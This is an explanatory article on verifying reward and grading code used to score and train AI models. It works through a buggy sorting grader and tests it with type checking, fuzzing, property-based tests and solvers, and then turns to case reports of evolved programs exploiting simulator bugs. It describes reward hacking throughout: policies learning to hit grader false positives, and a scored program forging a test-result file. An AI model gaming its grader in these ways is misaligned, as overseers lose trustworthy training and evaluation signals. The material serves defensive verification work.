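# Applying conventional software verification to reward and scoring code

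## What reward and scoring code does and how it goes wrong

A grader is a program that scores the output of an AI model. It may compare the model's answer to a math problem with an answer key and return 1 or 0, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Developers use these scores to rank models in benchmark tables and to train models, adjusting them so that answers resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely. They often use the same grader for both. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service that the company is now winding down, documents a single set of graders for evaluation and fine-tuning.

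A grader whose score feeds training is also called reward code. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a model viewed as a source of outputs with certain probabilities. Reward code has the same kinds of bugs as other software, and programmers have had tools for finding such bugs for decades. It is less settled how well those tools work on a program whose output a training run will then push upwards by any available route.

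### How a score trains a model

In earlier reinforcement learning on language models, the reward usually came from a second model trained on human ratings. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for the later stages of training, replaced that model with a function that checks whether the answer is right, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

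One training step goes as follows. The policy receives a prompt and produces a group of answers to it, say eight. The grader scores each answer. The training algorithm then compares each score with the average of the group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the widely used method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the comparison is

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

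where rᵢ is the score of answer i, G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose the grader accepts two of the eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. Had the grader accepted only one, that answer's advantage would have been 2.65. The rarer the success, the harder the push. When all eight score the same, the numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (The denominator is zero as well, so practical versions of the formula add a small constant to it. Without the constant, the training code would have a numerical bug of its own.)

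This arithmetic does not take into account whether an accepted answer is true. *DeepSeekMath* notes that all the training methods it reviews treat the reward signal as fully reliable, though nobody can guarantee that it is. Even PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions carefully labelled by trained annotators, has roughly 20% wrong labels, according to the paper.

Ranking involves no such feedback. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. Because outputs vary from run to run, developers run several trials per task and compare models by how often they pass. A bug in reward code changes the model being trained, while the same bug in a ranking grader makes the pass rate wrong and may lead people to choose the wrong model.

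### The parts of a grader

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the usual mathematics grader as a program that "extracts a substring, normalises it, and compares it" with a reference answer. Counting the steps before and after these, mistakes can occur in six places.

The grader first parses the output, turning raw text into a structured form such as a program or a record in the JSON data format. If a JSON record gives the same key twice with different values, many parsers keep one value and drop the other without a warning. Next, the grader extracts the answer from the rest of the output. In TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library from PyTorch, the reward parser for competition mathematics takes the model's answer from between a pair of answer tags and the reference answer from the box that marks the final result in the worked solution. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray,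 2026) studies deliberately built bugs, including a less strict extractor that accepts the first number anywhere in the response.

The code then normalises the answer by removing spaces, unifying notation, and perhaps turning 1/2 into 0.5. Small omissions matter here. Xin found widely used graders that accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop after it.

The grader then compares the model's answer with the reference. It may check whether two strings are identical, whether two numbers agree within some tolerance, or whether two formulas are symbolically equal. The TorchRL parser uses the symbolic check if an optional library is installed and otherwise compares strings. The same source code can therefore accept "0.5" for a reference of "1/2" on one computer and reject it on another. For programming tasks, the grader runs tests instead of comparing answers, so it has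 to start the model's program, stop it if it hangs, and collect the results.

A grader with several checks combines their results. An example in OpenAI's guide scores a name and an email address separately and returns the average, so a response with the wrong address can still earn up to 0.5. Anthropic describes two alternatives, requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold or requiring every check to pass.

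Last, the grader returns a number. In OpenAI's service, a grader that crashes or returns an invalid number yields a score of 0. This is a sensible default, but it makes a crash on a right answer look just like a wrong answer. Xin recorded crashes separately and found that one grader built on symbolic algebra accepted 87.3% of a set of rewritten right answers and crashed on the rest. Treating crashes as rejections can also make a grader look better than it is, since one that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to reject them all.

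### Three kinds of fault

Faults in graders differ in what has gone wrong, and so in who could notice.

An implementation bug makes code do something its author did not intend. For example, a grader might award full marks unless some test reports a failure. If its author misspells the name of the test folder, the grader finds no tests, collects an empty list of results with no failures in it, and returns 1 for any program. Empty inputs are one common source of such bugs, and number formats cause several others. A signed eight-bit counter wraps from 127 to −128 (overflow), so a program that passes 130 tests scores −126. Undefined operations such as zero divided by zero produce a special value, "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false, so a rule that rejects answers whose error exceeds the tolerance will not reject an answer whose error is "not a number".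 Equality checks can also reject right answers, because in Python the number 7 does not equal the text "7" unless the code converts one into the other, and rounding makes 0.1 + 0.2 differ slightly from 0.3.

Code has a specification gap when it does what its author intended, but that intention falls short of the task. For example, suppose a task asks for a program that sorts a list, and the grader checks only whether the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The grader has no bug in the ordinary sense, because the specification didn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. When a model exploits such a gap, the behaviour is called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its intended outcome.

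The trust boundary separates what the grader controls from what the scored model can change, and it fails when the grader relies on something the model can change. For example, a grader might run the submitted program and the tests in one folder, then read the verdict from a file that the tests leave there. The submitted program could write that file itself, record a pass for every test, and lock the file against changes. This can happen even if every line of the grader's code is correct. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such flaws in benchmarks for AI agents. It uses the term "isolation failure" when agent and evaluator share an environment, and "trusting untrusted output" when the evaluator relies on signals that the agent could have influenced.

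All three can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, but they call for different evidence. An author who sees the grader give full marks after running no tests will agree that this is a bug. The sorting grader's author has to be persuaded that it should check more than was originally asked for. The grader's source code alone might not show who can write to the folder.

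The borders between these categories are blurry. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking more coarsely, into flawed reward signals and environments with bugs or missing constraints, and calls even that boundary necessarily fuzzy, because reward and environment together define the task. Xin found a grader that accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. This is an implementation bug if the grader's author wanted to forgive rounding errors, but a specification gap if the author really meant "within 0.01%". To handle such ambiguity, Xin wrote a contract for each grader listing the forms of answer it is supposed to handle, and counted a rejection as a defect only when the contract covered the rejected answer. Xin says the contracts are a judgement call, and anyone who disputes them could arrive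 at a different count.

Some errors come from outside the code. Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter: wrong or incomplete reference answers, extraction and configuration, the checker or test suite itself, and access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. A wrong reference answer is a fault in the data, and a grader that compares responses with it perfectly still gives the wrong verdict. This fault belongs with the specification gaps because the reference answer is part of what the grader's author asks for.

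### False positives and false negatives

Whatever its cause, a fault does harm through wrong verdicts, and these come in two directions. Write c for a model's output, A(c) = 1 if the grader accepts it, and T(c) = 1 if it is truly correct. A false positive is the event

A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0

and a false negative is the reverse, A(c) = 0 and T(c) = 1. Ray singles out the false positive as the dangerous event, because it marks a region where a model can earn reward without solving the task. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects.

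Tests with a low false-positive rate can still accept more wrong programs than right ones. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) graded programs by the public tests that come with competition problems and compared the verdicts with true correctness. On one benchmark, TACO, the tests rejected 87.9% of a small model's wrong programs, a false-positive rate of about 12%. Yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. These figures imply that only around 6% of all the programs were right, so the wrong ones that passed outnumbered them. An accepted answer is least likely to be right on hard problems, where the model has most to learn. Xu and colleagues say that passing the tests means only that the checks found no violation.

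### Random and repeatable errors

How much a wrong verdict matters for training depends on whether it will happen again. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword or format.

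A grader with random errors might accept one wrong answer in ten and reject one right answer in five. A wrong answer then earns 0.1 on average and a right answer earns 0.8. Subtracting the group average removes what the two rewards share and leaves the difference of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. In general, as Gupta and Joshi set out, the difference is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. As long as it is above zero, training still favours right answers on average, but with a weaker signal. The policy cannot learn to exploit these errors because nothing in its output causes them.

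Suppose a grader has a single bug: it searches for the key anywhere in the response, so it accepts a response that lists every number from 1 to 100. That response earns 1 each time, as much as a right answer. If the policy solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts and produces a list five times in a hundred, training will reinforce lists five times as often as solutions. Lists become more common with each round, until almost every answer in a group is a list, all of them score 1, and the advantage of each is zero. The policy has then stopped learning to solve the problem, even though its training score is perfect. Xu and colleagues call such false positives "attractors" of the training process.

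A bug that accepts some odd string does no harm if the policy never writes that string. Gupta and Joshi reserve the word "exploitable" for systematic false positives that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce them. Repeatable false negatives are usually less harmful than false positives. For example, a policy that loses its reward whenever its output ends with a full stop can learn to leave out the full stop, but it still has to get the answer right.

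An error rate measured before training may not hold during training. Egashira and colleagues point out that random errors keep their rate as the policy changes, but the rate of systematic errors changes because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. A bug that affects one output in ten thousand at the start barely changes an average, but it may affect most outputs by the end of training. Finding it in advance means searching for the rare input that triggers it, and software testers have long experience with that kind of search.

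### What checking before training would have to do

Five ordinary software-checking techniques might find some of these faults before training starts: static analysis, fuzzing, property-based testing, differential testing and formal verification. The questions are which faults they can find, how much effort they take, and how to tell whether they worked.

Implementation bugs seem the easiest for a verification tool to find. Some rules hold for nearly any grader: it should not crash, its score should stay within the stated range, and it should not award full marks when no test has run. A tool can look for violations without knowing the right answers. No such general rule would have supplied the missing requirement in the sorting example. A tool's ability to find trust boundary problems depends largely on whether it examines only the grading function or also the files and processes around it.

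Checking a grader need not take much computing time. Ray, who argues that builders can measure a grader's reliability before training begins, ran all the experiments in plain Python on a local machine. But people have to spend time writing the rules and sifting out false alarms, which are warnings about bugs that do not exist. Repairs can also do harm, since a stricter grader may reject more right answers. The precaution that takes the least effort is one Anthropic recommends: writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes all of that task's graders. This can reveal a grader that rejects good work, but not one that accepts everything.

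When a tool reports a bug, anyone can check it by running the offending input through the grader and looking at the score. It is harder to tell whether a tool that reports nothing has missed a bug, because no program reliably computes the true correctness T(c). If one did, it would be used as the grader. Ray uses a stricter grader as a stand-in for T, and notes that zero false positives means zero on the cases the experiment generated. To learn what a tool misses, someone has to know about the bugs independently of the tool, either by planting them or by waiting until a trained model has found them.

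## Four techniques applied to one small grader

The grader below scores a program that a model wrote to sort lists of whole numbers. Other code has already run that program on several test lists and timed it.

```python
import numpy as np

def grade(results: dict[int, list[int]], skip: str,
          steps: int, runtime: float) -> float:
    if runtime > 2.0:                                  # too slow
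        return 0.0
    in_order = [out == sorted(out)                     # is the list in order?
                for label, out in results.items()
                if label != skip]                      # ignore the practice test
    if not all(in_order):
        return 0.0
    penalty = np.array([steps], dtype=np.int16) * 200  # 200 per step
    return float(1 - penalty[0] / 32767)
```

The argument `results` maps each test's number to the list the program returned for that test. `skip` is the number of a practice test that should not count. The calling code reads it from a settings file and passes it as a string. `steps` counts the actions the model took while writing the program, and `runtime` is in seconds. A program that passes earns 1, minus about 0.006 for each step.

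On most inputs the function does what its author wanted, but it has five defects.

The time limit does not reject a runtime of "not a number" (NaN), because NaN > 2.0 is false. Such a runtime could easily occur, since NumPy, the numerical library that the grader imports, returns NaN for the average of an empty list of measurements, and Python's standard JSON reader accepts NaN as a value.

The call to `all()` returns true for an empty list, so every program passes if the tests never ran and `results` is empty.

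The grader stores the penalty in a 16-bit integer, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. After 163 steps the penalty is 32,600 and the reward is 0.005. After 164 steps the penalty should be 32,800, but it wraps round to −32,736 and the reward jumps to 1.999. A model that wastes time can therefore receive twice the reward of one that solves the task at once.

The label comparison never finds a match because test numbers are integers, `skip` is text, and Python treats 0 and "0" as different. So the practice test always counts, and a program that fails only that test loses its reward.

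Finally, the grader has the same specification gap as the earlier sorting example. It checks only whether the output is in order, so a program that always returns an empty list passes, as one produced by an automatic repair tool once did. The other four defects are implementation bugs.

### Static analysis

The most common static analysis in Python is type checking. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number (`int`), text (`str`) or a number with a fractional part (`float`). A type checker such as mypy reads the types the author declared, follows them through the function without running it, and reports operations that use incompatible types.

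This is enough to find the mismatched label, because the declarations make every test number an `int` and `skip` a `str`. With its strict equality option on, mypy reports any comparison it determines is always true or always false. Such comparisons are often bugs, according to mypy's *Error codes for optional checks*. The option is off by default. Its warnings can be too picky, so the manual explains how to silence one on a single line.

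The warning depends on the declarations. If the author had declared `results` as a plain `dict`, mypy would have given its keys the type `Any`, which is compatible with every type, and the comparison would have passed. The same happens with labels read directly from a JSON file. Another option makes mypy reject the plain `dict`, so a team that turns it on can see where checking has lapsed. Type checkers also differ. *Non-overlapping type comparisons and Python type checkers* describes its author's surprise when a checker called ty gave no warning about a search for the text "one" in a list of integers. A grader with several practice tests would probably use the same kind of search.

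A type checker does not catch the other four defects. NaN is a valid `float`, an empty list is a valid list, and the checker does not calculate how large a penalty can grow.

Pattern rules work on the shape of the code. Semgrep, a widely used tool, takes a fragment of code with placeholders and finds every place that matches. A rule could look for an `if` that returns 0 when a value is greater than a limit. It would flag the time limit in this grader, but it would also raise a false alarm on the same construction applied to an integer, which can never be NaN. A second rule could flag any `all()` not preceded by a check of the list's length. CodeQL, another such tool, stores the program as a database and answers queries about it, including where data flows. One could ask whether `runtime` ever comes from a file that the scored program can write.

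Somebody has to think of each rule, but one rule can then check every grader in a codebase. Wang and colleagues built custom Semgrep rules into BenchJack, their system for auditing agent benchmarks, along with a tool that maps trust boundaries from the structure of the code. A text search is enough to find some dangers, such as a call to `eval()`, which runs text as a program. BenchJack uses these tools to assist an AI agent that does the auditing, because rules written in advance miss many logic errors.

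Interval analysis, a third kind of static analysis, can check the penalty for overflow. It replaces each number with the range of values it could take and carries the ranges through the arithmetic. If the model may take between 0 and 500 steps, the penalty lies between 0 and 100,000. A signed 16-bit integer can hold at most 32,767, so the analysis reports a possible overflow. If the model is limited to 163 steps, the range is 0 to 32,600, and the analysis proves that none of the 164 possible step counts can cause an overflow, without testing each one.

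Interval analysis raises false alarms because it doesn't track how values relate to each other. For a number x between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Mature interval analysers are also mostly for C and similar languages, and neither mypy nor a Semgrep pattern does this kind of arithmetic on NumPy arrays. Someone writing a Python grader might therefore have to work out the range by hand.

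None of these tools has any basis for catching the program that returns empty lists, because the grading function never receives the lists that the program had to sort. A pattern rule could flag `out == sorted(out)`, but anyone who thought to write that rule would already have found the defect.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs code on many generated inputs and checks for failures. Google's *Atheris*, a fuzzer for Python, starts with some strings of bytes and changes them at random, such as by flipping a bit or splicing two strings together. It records which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps any input that reaches a new part, so that it can mutate that input further. This coverage feedback lets the fuzzer get past one condition and then work on the next.

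The grader takes numbers and lists, so the tester writes a short piece of code, called a harness, to turn bytes into suitable arguments:

```python
def TestOneInput(data):
    fdp = atheris.FuzzedDataProvider(data)
    out = fdp.ConsumeIntListInRange(5, -9, 9)   # five numbers from -9 to 9
    steps = fdp.ConsumeIntInRange(0, 500)
    runtime = fdp.ConsumeFloat()
    grade({1: out}, "0", steps, runtime)
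```

This harness could run for days without reporting a failure. Atheris reports one when the code raises an uncaught exception, but all five defects make the grader return a wrong number without raising an exception. Coverage feedback does not help, because the grader executes the same lines for 163 steps as for 164. A few inputs are enough to reach every line of such a short function, and after that the fuzzer is choosing inputs at random.

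With more varied inputs, Atheris would find a sixth fault. If the submitted program returns `None` instead of a list, `sorted(None)` raises an exception and the grader crashes. mypy cannot warn of this because the declaration `list[int]` only describes what a well-behaved program returns. Step counts above 32,767 also crash the grader in current versions of NumPy, which raise an error when code tries to store such a number in 16 bits. That crash would lead the author to the right line, though for a different reason.

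A crash can be a sign of a more serious bug. Google's *What can Atheris do?* describes a library that reads YAML, a format for settings files. The library is documented as raising only one type of error, but Atheris triggered several others, including one when the library tried to read "-_" as a whole number. If a grader turns crashes into a score of 0, a bug like that could leave a correct answer without its reward.

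Graders that parse text pose a further problem, because the parser immediately rejects most random changes to a well-formed answer. In Google's example, a bug sits behind a decompression step, and Atheris makes more than four million attempts in the example log without getting past it. If the tester supplies a custom mutator, a function that decompresses the data, changes it and compresses it again, Atheris finds the bug within seconds. A mutator for a mathematics grader could keep the answer tags and change only the text between them. Atheris also has experimental support for regular expressions and for checks on how a string begins or ends, which graders often use to extract answers.

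The tester adds assertions to the harness to catch wrong rewards as well as crashes. An assertion is a statement that raises an exception if its condition is false. A final line asserting that the reward is at most 1 would expose the overflowing penalty almost at once. The fuzzer can still only find bugs triggered by inputs the harness can generate. Atheris offers `ConsumeFloat`, which may return NaN, and `ConsumeRegularFloat`, which never does, so a harness using the second would miss the NaN runtime whatever it asserted. The harness above also always supplies one test result, so no assertion in it could reveal what happens when there are no test results.

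### Property-based testing

In property-based testing the assertions come first. The tester states rules that should hold for every input and describes what the inputs look like, and the tool looks for an input that breaks a rule. Hypothesis is a Python library for this. Three rules for the grader might look as follows:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

tests = st.dictionaries(st.integers(0, 9), st.lists(st.integers()))

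@given(tests, st.integers(0, 500), st.floats())
def test_reward(results, steps, runtime):
    r = grade(results, "0", steps, runtime)
    assert 0 <= r <= 1                # the reward stays in range
    assert r == 0 or runtime <= 2.0   # slow programs earn nothing
    assert r == 0 or len(results) > 0 # no tests, no reward
```

The expressions that begin with `st.` are generators, which Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference* calls strategies. Hypothesis tries a hundred inputs by default. The penalty breaks the range rule for about a third of the step counts between 0 and 500, so a hundred tries are normally plenty to find a violation.

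The first failing input may be unwieldy, such as three test results and 291 steps. Hypothesis then shrinks it by removing items from lists and moving whole numbers towards zero for as long as the rule still fails. Here that should leave an empty `results` and exactly 164 steps. A programmer who sees 164 in the report, and 200 and 16 bits in the code, can work out most of the cause.

The range rule also catches an incomplete fix. Suppose the author replaces the 16-bit integer with a wider one. The penalty no longer wraps, but 164 steps now give a reward of −0.001 and 500 steps give about −2.05. The test fails again at 164 steps, this time because the reward is below the range, and the author learns that the penalty also needs a cap.

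The NaN runtime breaks the rule about slow programs, but the test finds this only if the generator produces NaN. `floats()` does so by default, but not once the tester sets a lower or upper bound. A tester might well write `floats(min_value=0)`, since runtimes can't be negative. The wording of the rule matters just as much. "If the runtime is greater than 2, the reward is 0" sounds equivalent to the rule above, but NaN is not greater than 2, so it gets past the test for the same reason it gets past the grader.

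The grader gives an empty `results` a reward of 1, which breaks the rule that no tests means no reward. Hypothesis can generate empty lists and dictionaries unless the tester sets a minimum size, so this case comes up often. The range rule would not catch it, because 1 is within range.

Catching the mismatched label requires a different kind of rule, which testers call a metamorphic relation. The tester can generate two versions of the practice test's output, grade both with everything else unchanged, and require the same reward. This rule compares the two scores with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know what either should be. In this grader, an unsorted practice list reduces the reward to 0 and a sorted one does not, so the check fails and exposes the defect.

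Repairing the label makes a new fault possible. If the practice test is the only one in `results`, the grader now skips it, `in_order` is empty, and `all()` returns true. The rule "no tests, no reward" does not catch this because it checks `results`, which still has one item, when it should count the tests that remain after skipping. This is a good reason to keep all the rules, and to reread them and run them again after each repair.

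That leaves the program that returns empty lists. The rule it breaks is that the output must be a permutation of the input, that is, the same items in some order:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_same_items(given_list, returned):
    r = grade({1: returned}, "0", 0, 0.1)
    assert r == 0 or sorted(given_list) == sorted(returned)
```

An input of [0] with an output of [] is enough to expose the flaw in the grader. Finding this counterexample is easy once the rule is written, but writing the rule means noticing that the grader's original requirement was incomplete. The fix also changes the grader's arguments, because the grader now needs the original lists.

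Even this rule is easy to get slightly wrong. The introductory example in the Hypothesis documentation tests a sorting function by checking that the output is in order and that the input and output are equal as sets. Sets ignore repetition, so a function that turns [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3] would pass even though it drops a 3. Comparing the two sorted lists, as above, avoids the problem.

All these rules stop the grader from rewarding too much, so a grader that always returned 0 would satisfy them. The tester therefore also needs at least one rule that stops the grader from rewarding too little, such as that a correctly sorted list always earns a positive reward when the program is fast and the model took few steps.

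### Differential testing

A second grader can replace explicit rules. The tester runs both graders on the same inputs and looks at each case where they disagree. Ray tested deliberately faulty graders against stricter ones in this way. For the sorting task, the second grader could sort the original list with Python's built-in function and compare the results. It would reject the empty lists, and the tester would see the disagreement without having to write a rule that the output must be a permutation of the input.

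Google counts this among the best uses of Atheris and gives the example of two libraries that translate international domain names. For one name containing two unusual characters, the libraries gave different results, so the same address would have led to two websites. The disagreement proves that at least one library is wrong, but a person still has to find out which.

The method cannot reveal a mistake that both programs share. If the second grader also uses `runtime > 2.0`, both graders accept NaN and their results agree. Copying code is an obvious way to share this mistake, but two people may well write such a natural line independently.

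### Symbolic execution and solvers

Testing runs code on one input at a time, while symbolic execution runs it on placeholders for unknown values and collects the conditions under which it takes each path. The Fuzzing Book's *Symbolic Fuzzing* explains this with a function that classifies a triangle by its sides a, b and c. The function takes the path that returns "Equilateral" only when a == b, a == c and b == c are all true. The tester gives these conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, and gets back three side lengths that make the function return "Equilateral".

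In the sorting grader, the path to a positive reward begins with the condition that `runtime > 2.0` is false. If the runtime is a real number, it must then be at most 2, so no program can evade the time limit. But a floating-point runtime can also be NaN, which makes the condition false too. A tool that models floating-point numbers as real numbers would find nothing wrong with the line.

CrossHair symbolically executes Python code using the Z3 solver. CrossHair's *How Does It Work?* explains that it calls the function with objects that behave like integers or strings but carry formulas. When the program reaches an `if`, CrossHair uses Z3 to check whether the condition can be true, false, or either. If only one outcome is possible, execution follows that branch. If both are possible, CrossHair picks one at random, adds that choice to the conditions for the current run, and can choose differently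 in a later run. When a rule fails or an exception occurs, Z3 supplies concrete values that cause the failure or exception.

CrossHair also needs the tester to provide rules. According to CrossHair's *The Details*, it does not analyse a function that has no precondition (a rule about its inputs) or postcondition (a rule about its result). A postcondition that is always true is enough to start a search for exceptions, but that search would find as little as fuzzing without assertions. With the rules from the Hypothesis test, CrossHair can look for a NaN runtime or an empty `results`. It can also run as the search engine inside Hypothesis, so the tester writes the rules only once.

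CrossHair's *Changelog* records that version 0.0.58 began trying NaN and the infinities for every floating-point argument. It warns users to expect new counterexamples and suggests adding a precondition that the number is finite to avoid them. In the sorting grader, that precondition would exclude the input that exposes the defect. Since version 0.0.72, CrossHair has occasionally used Z3's exact model of floating-point arithmetic instead of approximating with real numbers. This can be extremely slow, and the developers suggest allowing many minutes for a single path.

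The overflowing penalty is harder for CrossHair. CrossHair represents Python integers as Z3's mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. This is correct for Python's own integers but not for those in a 16-bit NumPy array. Much of NumPy is compiled code, and CrossHair's changelog lists many compiled functions that can't take a symbolic value, so CrossHair has to choose a concrete value before calling them. If the same happens with the step count, CrossHair tests only one step count per run and may miss those that cause an overflow.

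The tester can get around this by giving the arithmetic to Z3 directly. The question is at which step count n the penalty first exceeds the 16-bit limit:

```python
from z3 import Int, solve

n = Int("n")
solve(200 * n > 32767, 200 * (n - 1) <= 32767)   # [n = 164]
```

The first condition puts the penalty above the limit after n steps, and the second keeps it within the limit one step earlier. Only 164 satisfies both. Z3 finds it by reasoning about the inequalities. It would be just as quick if the limit were in the billions, where random testing with small step counts would never reach the answer. But the tester had to put 32,767 in the query, so they must already have suspected the 16-bit integer. Z3 also has fixed-width integers that wrap around on overflow, as hardware integers do. With those, the tester only has to state the width and can ask whether a non-negative step count ever leads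 to a negative penalty.

CrossHair's *Limitations* warns that finding no counterexample does not guarantee that the rule holds. By default, CrossHair stops after five runs in a row without significant progress. For a search lasting hours, its documentation suggests setting this number in the hundreds or thousands. CrossHair runs the code with imperfect protection against changes to the disk, so nobody should use it on a function that launches submitted programs. It also requires code that always does the same thing on the same inputs. The sorting grader meets this condition because it receives the runtime as an argument instead of measuring it.

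### What a full proof would add

A proof covers every input, including those that no test or search has tried. It starts from a written specification. For a repaired version of the grader, with the penalty capped at 32,767, the specification could be:

0 ≤ reward ≤ 1, and

reward > 0 exactly when runtime ≤ 2, steps ≤ 163, at least one test counts, and every test that counts has an output equal to its input in sorted order.

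The first part has a short proof. The penalty p is the smaller of 200 × steps and 32,767, and the number of steps is never negative, so 0 ≤ p ≤ 32,767. Dividing p by 32,767 therefore gives a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting that number from 1 gives a result in the same range. The proof covers all of the infinitely many possible step counts. A proof checker could confirm each line of it, and would reject the proof if someone later removed the cap.

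The proof assumes that the step count is never negative. The grader doesn't enforce this, so the calling code must. The proof also has to describe the computer's arithmetic correctly. If it assumed unlimited integers, one could validly prove that the original grader never returns more than 1, since a penalty of zero or more can only lower the reward, but the real program would still return 1.999.

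A proof also does not supply a requirement missing from the specification. If the specification requires only that each output be sorted, a proof that the grader enforces this will succeed, but a program that returns empty lists will still earn the full reward.

### Ready-made checks for reinforcement learning environments

Some reinforcement learning libraries include checks for environments, which are programs that receive an action and return an observation and a reward. These checks need no rules from the user. Gymnasium defines a common interface for environments, and Stable-Baselines3 provides training algorithms that use it. Both have a `check_env` function. One could wrap the sorting grader in an environment in which each action edits the program and the reward comes from `grade`.

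Gymnasium mostly checks the interface. It checks the declared ranges of actions and observations, and it confirms that resetting the environment twice with the same random seed gives equivalent observations. It then takes one random action and inspects the result. Another test resets the environment, takes an action, resets with the same seed, repeats the action, and checks that the reward is the same. A NaN reward fails this test because NaN does not equal itself, but the error message attributes the failure to the environment being unpredictable. Gymnasium skips this test for environments declared nondeterministic.

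The other library, Stable-Baselines3, requires the reward to be an integer or a floating-point number, as *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker* shows. Its checker is stricter with observations, and raises an error listing the offending values if an observation lies outside its declared range. Rewards have no declared range, so the checker cannot test them this way.

The same file contains a small differential test. Some environments set a goal, such as moving an object to a given place, and compute the reward from the goal and the result. For these, Stable-Baselines3 computes the reward for a single case and for a batch of two identical cases, and requires the rewards to match. A test like this could catch a grader that works on single answers but fails on batches.

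Another test checks for invalid numbers by taking ten random actions and looking for NaN and infinity with the VecCheckNan wrapper. The wrapper monitors actions, observations and rewards, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs*. Its code, in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_check_nan*, issues a warning by default and raises an error only if the user chooses that setting. The wrapper is useful, according to the guide, because NumPy can raise an error when a floating-point calculation overflows, but adding 1 to an existing NaN produces another NaN without an error.

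None of this would catch any of the five defects, because in each case the reward is an ordinary number. The NaN runtime disappears inside the comparison and never reaches the reward, and 1.999 is a valid floating-point number. The penalty defect would go uncaught anyway, because ten actions are far fewer than 164.

### The defects and the tools side by side

In the table, "with rule" means that the tool finds the defect only if someone has written the relevant rule. The fuzzing column assumes a harness without assertions. If the harness had assertions and the inputs could reach the defect, the entries would match those for property-based testing. Differential testing has no column because the second grader serves as the rule in every row.

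| Defect | Static analysis | Fuzzing for crashes | Property-based testing | Symbolic execution or solver | Environment checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaN runtime passes the time limit | With rule: flag limits that use "greater than" | Missed | With rule: a rewarded program took at most 2 seconds; the generator must produce NaN | With rule: the same, with no precondition that numbers are finite | Missed |
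| Empty results pass | With rule: flag `all()` without a length check | Missed | With rule: no tests, no reward | With rule: the same | Missed |
| Penalty overflows at 164 steps | With rule: a range for the step count, in an analyser that models 16-bit integers | Missed for step counts up to 32,767 | With rule: the reward lies between 0 and 1 | With rule: the same, plus a 16-bit model of the penalty | Missed |
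| Label never matches | Found by mypy, with strict equality on and types declared | Missed | With rule: the practice test does not affect the reward | With rule: the same | Missed |
| Empty output counts as sorted | Missed | Missed | With rule: the output is a permutation of the input | With rule: the same | Missed |

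## Case reports from simulators and early reinforcement learning

The sorting grader is a made-up example, but researchers have run into real defects of the same kinds since the 1990s, usually because an optimiser found them first. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs or programs, copy the high scorers with random changes, and repeat. The scoring program, called a fitness function, does the job of a grader. If the candidates are robots or vehicles, a physics simulator supplies the fitness function's inputs, and a bug in the simulator distorts the result as much as a bug in the fitness function would.

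The collection describes what went wrong and often how people noticed and fixed it. Lehman and colleagues did not run checking tools on the old code, so any claim about which tool would have caught a bug, including those below, is a judgement in hindsight.

### Simulated physics

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher in Sweden, tried to evolve control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable and brakes. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a simulator that calculated where the aircraft stopped and the forces on the cable, the aircraft's hook and the pilot. Programs received penalties for exceeding limits on these values, and a perfect program would score zero.

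According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were creating forces so large that the force calculation overflowed and sometimes returned zero. A force of zero counted as no strain, so the most violent braking earned the best score.

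The exact fault is uncertain. Lehman and colleagues call it a floating-point overflow and say that numbers too large to store "roll-over" to zero. Integers wrap round in this way, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity. A later step, such as dividing by the infinite value, could still have produced the zero. The collection also places the system on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt says it was on a runway. The collection does not describe a repair, but in Feldt's published runs the best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, which suggests that he had fixed the simulator by then.

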